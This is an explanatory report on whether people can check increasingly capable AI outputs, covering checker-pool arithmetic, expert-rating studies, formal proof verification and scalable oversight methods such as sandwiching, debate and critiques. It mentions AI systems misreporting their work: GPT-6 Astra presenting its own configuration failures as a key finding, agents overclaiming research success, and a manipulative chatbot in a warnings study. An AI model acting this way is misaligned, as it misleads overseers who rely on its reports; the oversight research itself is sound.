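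Curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, shows how much work it takes to sort reports even when experts can test them. During 2025 and early 2026, the project received so many worthless reports of security flaws that it stopped offering payment for them. By April 2026 the reports were much better, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of curl's lead developer, but only about 15% to 16% described confirmed security flaws. Many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters now used AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity publicly and only more serious ones privately, according to the same blog.

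Curl's developers can often test a report by running the program, but an AI developer would need doctors to assess reports about medical answers. If a doctor took five minutes over each of the 2,260 reports in the earlier example, finding the 300 errors would take 188 hours.

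## Whether the pool of capable checkers is shrinking

An AI developer that needs doctors to sort reports about medical answers can hire them, because the world has millions of doctors. Far fewer people can judge a new proof in quantum field theory. As AI systems improve, more of their output may come to resemble that proof, in that hardly anybody can tell whether it is right. The argument that this is happening has four premises:

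1. Some errors escape everyone whose competence is well below the level of the output.
2. AI outputs increasingly exceed the competence of the people who use them.
3. Human competence does not rise at the same pace.
4. No other check fills the gap.

If all four are true, fewer and fewer people can catch some of the errors in AI outputs. The number of errors that go undetected may still not rise, because it also depends on how many the outputs contain.

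### How fast the pool could shrink

Suppose competence in some field follows a bell curve among a chatbot's 100 million users, and a user can check an answer only if their competence is at least as high as the answer's level.

| Level of the answer | Users who could check it | Share of the pool in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 million | |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 16 million | 1 in 3 |
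| 2 standard deviations | 2.3 million | 1 in 7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 135,000 | 1 in 17 |
| 4 standard deviations | 3,000 | 1 in 43 |

Each equal step up in the level of the answers removes a larger share of the remaining checkers. For the same reason, small changes in human competence have a large effect on how many people can check the hardest answers. In the table, that number is about 3,000. It would rise to about 23,000 if better training raised everyone's competence by half a standard deviation, and fall to about 340 if everyone's competence dropped by the same amount.

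These figures are an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has measured competence on such a scale and a bell curve may fit badly at the extremes. Expertise also varies by field. A cardiologist may be near the top of one scale and in the middle of most others, so a large share of users could check some AI answers at a high level, though usually not the answers they ask for. Fewer people can check answers that combine fields. If one user in 1,000 is good enough in each of two unrelated fields, only about 100 of the 100 million are good enough in both.

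The table also doesn't show whether a capable checker ever sees the answer. A patient who asks a chatbot about two drugs may live next door to a pharmacist and never think to show her the reply.

### Whether a checker has to be as good as the system

The best-known evidence that outsiders can't reliably check some answers comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It was created partly to help study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. People who had a doctorate in the question's field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

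The question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong, so the gap between the two groups is probably smaller for the questions people normally ask. The study also tested whether people could find right answers, not whether they could spot wrong ones. Still, the outsiders could check each option against the web, and it helped them very little. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, but current models score higher than the experts did, so even those experts may not be able to judge a current model's answers reliably.

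In a simple model, an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 98% right. A checker answers the same questions independently and objects whenever their answers differ.

| How often the checker is right | Errors caught, of 20 | Right answers objected to, of 980 | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 392 | 3% |
| 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 19.6 | 50% |
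| 99.5% | 19.9 | 4.9 | 80% |

The checker who is right 90% of the time still catches most of the errors, but five out of six of her objections are mistaken. If she knows this, she may reasonably stop objecting, and then she catches no errors. A checker must be about as accurate as the system for her objections to be right half the time.

This model assumes that the checker can only compare answers. Most people who defend human checking would reject that assumption, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone shown 89 and 97 can multiply them. This check works no matter how clever the system that found the factors is.

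Checking is easier here because somebody has specified a test, which is whether the product is 8,633, and any answer that passes it is right. Much of the work people give to AI has no such test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

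Someone who read only the conclusion would think that AI models fail surprisingly often at the task. To catch the error, a reader has to ask why the runs failed and know that a tight limit can cause failures. Once a researcher has written down the test "make sure every run had room to finish", an assistant with no training could apply it. Much of the expertise goes into writing such a test, and without one, a lay user can only compare the answer with what they already believe.

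People can also detect many errors without any expertise, such as contradictions and invented sources. The first premise is only that there are some errors that people well below the output's level can't detect. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show what share of all errors these are.

### How well experts do

Expertise is not enough to catch most errors, even under favourable conditions. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They recruited 12 raters from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and teaching experience, who first scored 12 videos on their own. The raters then saw the system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly changed some of the scores by at least two points.

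The raters had already watched the videos and formed their own opinions, and the researchers had told them that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores. They still caught only 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers kept for the analysis. Their false alarm rate was 10%, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Larger errors were easier to catch, but not by as much as one might expect:

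| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The raters missed 45% of the four-point errors, which turn the worst possible score into the best or the reverse. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score.

The study probably makes experts look somewhat worse than they are. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the system's scores. A single researcher decided which scores were correct, taking the AI system's comments into account. But the researchers removed any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video, so the remaining errors should have been easier to catch than many in real use.

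The raters also weren't necessarily experts in the subject of each video. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during the stage called prophase I. Cells actually copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI system flagged it. One rater commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Biology teachers would have been much more likely to catch the error, so treating expertise as a single scale is misleading.

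Experts make mistakes even when they write the answers that others will treat as the truth. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of about 2,500 difficult questions that specialists in many fields wrote for AI models. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), the research organisation FutureHouse used human experts and an AI system that searches the scientific literature to check the text-only questions in those subjects. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's makers then reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers.

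One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and those decayed almost at once. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid and too reactive to count as noble. A chemist could spend an afternoon arguing about this, but the exam's instructions did not require reviewers to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

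The organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it, which raised the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose specialists propose 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models answer correctly 80% of the time. The models will fail about 190 of the 950 sound questions. They will also appear to fail nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because the organisers will mark correct answers to those questions as wrong. About 240 questions will go to review, and about 50 of those, or 21%, will be faulty, compared with 5% of the original set. If the models answered correctly 95% of the time, about half of the questions sent to review would be faulty.

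This is the same effect as in the table of objections. The better the model, the more often a disagreement between model and expert means that the expert is wrong. Faulty answer keys are common elsewhere too, or at least hard to rule out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that of eight AI benchmarks it had examined, it verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information to decide about the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

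### How far outputs exceed their users

AI outputs have exceeded the competence of strictly lay users from the start. The argument that the pool of capable checkers is shrinking therefore requires that outputs are also beginning to exceed the competence of people with training.

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all, and might still not understand it.

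Other kinds of work look very different. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two have nearly the same score on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. In the previous round, a month earlier, the two leading models each scored 65%, and Hong and her colleagues wrote that they would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

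*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) likewise found that AI agents fell well short of human researchers. The agents tried to invent an AI training technique that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

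Epoch's staff are therefore still better than the models at this work, and they can see what the models get wrong. But they also set the tasks and do this work for a living. A journalist who asked a model for the same report would see confidently stated findings and a chart, and might easily mistake the failed runs for a discovery. The models have surpassed many of the people who would read such a report, but not the people who write them.

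Even this lead may not last. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, and its staff will presumably look at each chart a little less closely than before.

People can also choose to use AI only for work they are competent to check. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) includes seven technical lemmas and propositions proved by AI models, but the mathematicians developed the main ideas themselves. They had the models write the proofs one at a time and reviewed each carefully before including it. They knew what the lemmas were for and had written almost everything around them, so they were about as well placed as anyone could be to find a mistake. This ability to choose is the most serious objection to the second premise,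 because the level of the answers people receive depends on what they ask for as well as on what the models can do. An office worker who has a chatbot tidy up her emails can still check the result however good the model gets.

This approach has limits, though. The mathematicians gave up some speed to keep control of their proof. A company may feel unable to do the same if its competitors accept whatever the models produce. Patients can't choose their illnesses, and may have one they don't understand.

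### Whether people can keep up

The third premise would be true even if people's skills stayed the same while AI systems improved. More worryingly, using AI may make people's skills worse. Critics most often cite evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system to point out suspicious growths. The doctors used the system for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after:

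| | Examinations | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, doctors who have got used to waiting for the AI to point something out will be worse at finding what it misses.

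However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The last row of the table also suggests that skill wasn't the only thing that changed. Earlier trials had generally found that such systems raise the detection rate, but the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with the system's help than they had before it was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both of the later figures. Help from the system would explain the difference between those two figures even if the doctors' own skill had not changed. The study is therefore only weak evidence that three months with AI makes experienced doctors a fifth worse, but it does justify a trial that separates these explanations.

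A more general reason to expect some loss of competence, mainly among people who are still learning, is that AI can take away the practice they need. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the field must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback in which to learn them. Trainees usually get that practice from routine cases, which employers hand to AI first. A junior lawyer who has never had to search for precedents may not be suspicious of one that fits the case perfectly.

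AI could also make people more competent. A trainee can ask a chatbot to explain a mistake at any hour, as many times as she needs. A gain of half a standard deviation would multiply the number of people at the top of the earlier scale by seven, so good AI tutoring could matter more than the loss of routine practice. But AI tutoring could also make people less competent, since learners who used Li and colleagues' statistics tutor did much worse on the topics it got wrong. Nobody yet seems to have followed trainees for long enough to know which effect is larger.

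But even a large gain would happen only once, while models improve from month to month and training a specialist takes a decade. On balance, the third premise seems likely to hold in most fields, and it doesn't depend on the colonoscopy result.

### Whether something else can do the checking

Lean can check that a proof is valid without a human reading it. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of volunteers compiled its 17 million lines on their own computers, and the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct within a day. Very few of these volunteers could have found the proof, and nobody could have read it in a day, so it hardly mattered how many people had competence near the output's level.

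The check was quick partly because the Riemann hypothesis is short to state, and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what it means. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of a result that is harder to state. It concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. The proof establishes that a version of the theory without matter exists, in a precise mathematical sense, in four dimensions.

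OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, including David Gross, a Nobel laureate, and Arthur Jaffe, who helped write the official statement of the problem. By early November they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a series of public statements. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard part was deciding "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

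The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its result was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof then passed. A proof checker would have accepted the weaker theorem, and so would almost everyone else, because noticing the gap takes a thorough knowledge of what makes something a Yang–Mills theory. The committee's work resembled what Epoch's staff did with the failed runs, but perhaps only a few hundred people in the world could have helped with it.

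The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Proof checkers do not detect this, because missing credit does not affect whether a theorem is valid. Only someone who knows the earlier papers can recognise them under new notation. Even if the proof had been perfect, a lay reader of the announcement would have come away with a wrong idea of how much of the work was new.

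At first, only five people were allowed to read the proof, as Lausson (2026) noted in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, an article on the French site Numerama. That doesn't mean only five people were capable of checking it. Mathematicians pressed the committee to publish, according to his *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026), so there was no shortage of willing readers. The committee plans to recruit more experts. Still, the written version of the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and the people who can judge it have other work to do.

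A shortage of checking time may arrive before a shortage of competent checkers. In October 2026 OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model's attempts at about 4,000 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about half were unverified at release. If each of those took a week to check, one specialist would need about seven years of working time. In late November the committee on Yang–Mills theory stopped holding back OpenAI's remaining material and published it marked as unassessed, but it did so because it thought the whole field should decide on such delays, not because it lacked time.

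Specialists can dispute even formal statements. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one.

Outside mathematics, the most obvious candidate for checking AI outputs is another AI system. Goldfarb and colleagues describe a way to make experts' time go further. They interview specialists about how they judge AI answers, turn their reasoning into written standards, have other experts label examples, and then adjust an AI judge until it reproduces those labels. In judging whether answers about the news were neutral, the AI scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a measure that combines the share of real problems it finds with the share of its flags that are justified (1 is perfect). A leading model without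 this preparation agreed with the experts much less.

All five researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such systems, but the approach is sensible and a real objection to the fourth premise. A specialist's judgements from one afternoon could be used to check millions of answers. That solves the shortage of expert hours, but not the shortage of expertise, because the judge learns to agree with the experts and so will also accept any error they would have accepted. All 12 of Dong and colleagues' raters accepted the mistake about meiosis, and a judge trained to reproduce their ratings would have had no basis for rejecting it.

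An AI judge more capable than the people who trained it might catch more errors, as EduPanel did with meiosis. But people would need some reason to believe its objections, and they couldn't test them in the usual way. One reason for doubt is that the models in Epoch's study preferred their own work to better work by people. Some methods, such as debate between two models, try to get around this problem by having AI systems expose each other's mistakes to a weaker judge.

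Non-experts can also check some outputs against results, without an expert's help, as in Goldman's example of eclipse predictions. This kind of check gets no harder as AI systems improve. It helps little with credence goods, which include much of medicine and law, because buyers can't judge their quality even after using them.

The fourth premise is therefore false for some outputs and close to true for others. Formal proofs of well-known statements, programs with complete tests, and forecasts of next week's events can all be checked without relying on a pool of capable people. There is usually no such check for advice about one person's illness or for a report whose conclusion depends on how somebody set up an experiment.

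### Fewer errors and less knowledge of them

Even where all four premises hold, users may be better off than before. Suppose an older system gets 20% of its answers wrong and users catch half of those errors, so 10% of its answers are wrong without users noticing. If a newer system gets 4% wrong and users catch only a tenth of the errors because they are much subtler, that figure falls to 3.6%.

| Per 1,000 answers | Older system | Newer system |
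|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 4 |
| Errors that pass | 100 | 36 |

The share of answers with an undetected error falls from 10% to 3.6%, although users have become five times worse at catching errors. Even if they stopped checking altogether, at most 4% of the answers could mislead them, which is still below 10%. In general, if a newer system's error rate is below the share of the older system's answers that contained an undetected error (here 10%), users will miss fewer errors per 1,000 answers, however bad they are at finding them. Anyone who argues that a shrinking pool of checkers makes AI more harmful has to explain why this arithmetic doesn't apply.

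One possible reason is that people ask more questions. If users trusted the newer system enough to ask it three times as many questions, 108 errors would go unnoticed instead of 100. They would also get far more right answers, so this alone would not be a disaster. A second reason is that the remaining errors could be worse. Thirty-six wrong drug doses are more harmful than 100 wrong dates, and people will presumably trust a better system with more serious questions. Neither reason follows from the argument about checkers, so each needs its own evidence.

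People do get worse at judging how many errors remain. Users of the two systems see only the errors they catch, which fall from 100 to 4 per 1,000 answers, so the newer system looks 25 times as reliable to them. In fact it makes one fifth as many errors, and the number that users miss has fallen by less than two thirds. If users assume that they still catch half of the errors, they will conclude that they miss about four per 1,000 answers, when they actually miss 36.

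A second checker normally helps to estimate how many errors both people have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks. If two people independently checked the older system's 1,000 answers, each would find about 100 errors, and about 50 would appear on both lists. The first person would have found about half of the errors on the second person's list, which suggests that the first person finds about half of all errors, so there would be about 200 in total.

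With the newer system, each person finds about four of the 40 errors. There is about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that their lists share no errors, in which case the method gives no estimate. If shared blind spots lead both people to find the same four easy errors, the method gives an estimate of only four, and the pair will be wrongly reassured. The low-prevalence effect would make both problems worse, because people also miss more errors when errors are rare.

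To decide whether a doctor must still read every AI-written summary, a hospital needs to know how many errors its staff miss, but the staff can report only the errors they catch. The hospital could plant errors, as Dong and colleagues did, and measure what share the staff find. If they find a tenth of the planted errors and four real ones, there are probably about 40 real errors in total. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones, and inventing errors as subtle as the system's requires someone about as capable in the subject as the system.

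## Methods that help people judge answers beyond their competence

A hospital may have nobody capable enough to invent realistic errors, but it still has to judge its AI system's summaries. Researchers call this scalable oversight, the problem of how weaker judges can reliably evaluate more capable systems. Most proposed solutions use AI systems to help the judge, even though the judge can't fully trust those systems either.

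These methods are hard to test when nobody knows the right answers, because there is no way to check whether the judges got them right. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design.

Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model. They can question it however they like, but they can't ask an expert or read anything an expert has written on the subject. Experts mark the results at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a model that surpassed all human experts, except that here experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

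For example, people without medical training might try a method for getting a chatbot to give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. Doctors would then grade the advice. If it was bad, the researchers would change the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, because no experts could grade the answers of a sufficiently capable model. The non-experts must also be able to tell whether the method has worked, since otherwise its right answers are of limited use to them.

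### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to mark the answers. Participants could chat with the model, an Anthropic assistant from 2022, but not retrain it. Some questions came from the MMLU benchmark, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about a story of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes, too little time to read it all.

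| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants found that it helped to ask for definitions and specific facts before asking for an answer. Some asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation between questions, to see whether its answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for a quotation that they could look for in the text.

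The study had only ten participants, five for each task, and the researchers excluded the best one from each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they didn't fit the design. Excluding them was reasonable, but they were also the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real users of a superior model would not.

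People were also poor at knowing when they were right. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. The researchers combined the four remaining participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. When this vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Knowledge that the model lacked

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had contributed to the good results. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the conversations and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had sent the model more than one message, which doesn't fit that explanation well. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.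 The story questions showed no such pattern.

This doesn't prove that cross-examination did any harm, because difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain could have come from a much simpler strategy, in which participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

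By a rough calculation, that strategy could account for the 75.4% that participants scored with the model's help. Participants scored 57.2% alone. If they did so by knowing some answers and guessing the rest from four options, they knew about 43%. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If participants copied its answers to the 57% of questions they didn't know, they would score 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 75.6%.

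The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people always recognize when they know an answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The calculation still shows that the whole improvement could have occurred without anyone catching an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone.

This kind of gain shrinks as models improve. The calculation multiplies the share of answers that people know by the share that the model gets wrong, which gives about 18 percentage points here. The gain would be about 2 points with a model that was right 95% of the time, and zero with a model that correctly answered every question its users could.

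### Law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues therefore tried questions that few lay users could answer from memory. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

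Participants first answered each question alone and estimated their chance of being right. Then they questioned GPT-3.5, using tips based on what had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, and answered again. They couldn't search the web and typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

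In the published figures, the model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and the participant ended up with the right answer in 72 of these, a hit rate of 37.5%. For the overall accuracy to be 71%, participants must also have rejected about 103 of the model's 576 right answers, a false alarm rate of about 18%. These rates give a d' of about 0.6, which means participants could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent. But right answers were three times as common, so participants lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

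The researchers read all 72 successful conversations. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time and stuck to it, so there was no error to catch. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Cross-examination therefore worked as intended in about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would work less well on a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

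### Arguments for both answers

Before the conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The arguments made people more cautious. The conversation raised the odds they gave the model's original answer about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for people who hadn't read the arguments.

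People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but overall they scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point improvement on those would have raised the overall score by only 4 points. A study needs many more participants to detect such a small change reliably. The benefit also came from an unplanned analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than a result the researchers had predicted.

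People were more cautious after reading both arguments, but the probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average. If people have no better information, deferring confidently to a model that is right three times out of four is not a bad policy, even though it means accepting every error.

### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study had far more time and could search the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, researched it online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

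The freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a lay person in a useful direction.

Checking GPT-4's answers made both groups more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This happened even among later recruits, who earned an extra $15 for every question they got right. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but a freelancer who had just spent 20 minutes checking a wrong answer was typically more confident in it than before.

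Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Suppose a wrong answer consists of nine true statements and a false one that the answer depends on. A careful reader who checks five of the statements at random will miss the false one half the time and find support for all five. Nahar and colleagues' participants, who judged short answers with the help of web searches, had less opportunity to make this mistake.

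Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everybody else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is tiny, but seeing the model's answer seems to have pulled people's scores towards the model's own 75%, which helped the worst researchers and held back the best.

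### How debate and critiques work

The freelancers had no way of knowing which of GPT-4's statements mattered most. A second AI system might be able to tell them. In the simplest method, a critique, one model answers a question, another writes down what it thinks is wrong with the answer, and a person reads both and decides. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds replies:

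1. A model gives an answer and argues for it.
2. A second model defends a different answer or attacks a particular claim in the argument.
3. Each responds to the other, and the dispute narrows to smaller and smaller claims.
4. The judge decides who is right about the claim that remains.

In the full version, developers also train the models by rewarding whichever one convinces the judge. The idea is that an argument for a wrong answer must contain an error somewhere, and the opponent gains by pointing it out, so the judge doesn't have to be able to find it. But this works only if true arguments tend to be more convincing than false ones after the judge has heard both sides.

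One of Recchia and colleagues' questions shows how a critic could help. It asks which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences are identical except that one uses *klaku* where the other uses *krixa*. Suppose a model chooses the sentence with *krixa*, explains the grammar correctly and at length, and mentions in passing that *krixa* means "cry". A diligent lay user could spend 20 minutes checking the grammar and find no errors.

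A critic now objects that the grammar is irrelevant because both sentences share it, and that the only question is which word means crying at a funeral. According to the critic, *krixa* means to cry out or scream, whereas *klaku* means to weep. The user still knows no Lojban, but can settle the question by looking up the two words in a dictionary.

The user doesn't have to trust the critic either, because they could catch a false objection just as quickly by checking the dictionary. If the two sentences had differed only in word order, the critic could still have pointed out the difference, but the user would have needed to know Lojban grammar to judge who was right.

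### Early results with human judges

In several early experiments on debate, human judges answered questions about a story that they couldn't read but the debaters could quote. In studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser (known as consultancy). Khan and colleagues tested AI judges as well as people. They found that as the single adviser became more capable, judges agreed with it more often and so became less accurate.

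These experiments gave debate two advantages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped less when judges could see the text themselves, so part of the benefit probably came from the quotations. The single adviser also had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a chatbot normally argues for the answer it considers right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had helped human judges more than reading a modern frontier model's argument for its own preferred answer.

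Some experiments with people also support the use of critiques. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the critiques sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with 120 people, in which warnings from a weaker model cut a manipulative chatbot's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4% but also raised some false alarms about honest chatbots.

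### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden texts or forced positions, but every participant, including the judge, was an AI model. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle that required working out a rule from coloured grids. A critic then decided whether it agreed with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also did this after reading only the strong model's defence of its solution.

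The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions (100 is perfect). The table shows how many points the critic added:

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
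| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judges' hit rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points while their false alarm rate stayed about the same, so the critic improved their discrimination rather than just making them more suspicious. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and replies between the two sides added nothing measurable. A single critique is also much cheaper than a debate and quicker to read.

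In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections against the problem. Neither was true of the other two pairs, whose judges checked less themselves once a critic joined and treated its disagreement as one more opinion. A person who did the same would be back in the position of Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts without being able to assess their arguments.

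Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The study also doesn't show that people would behave like the AI judges. Still, a critic's objection seems unlikely to help much if the reader can't or doesn't check it. Objections are easy to check in programming problems and puzzles, because a judge can try an input that breaks the program or compare a rule with the example grids.

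The capability gap between judge and system also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested AI models of different strengths in four games in which one side oversees the other. It expressed the models' general capability as Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as many game points.

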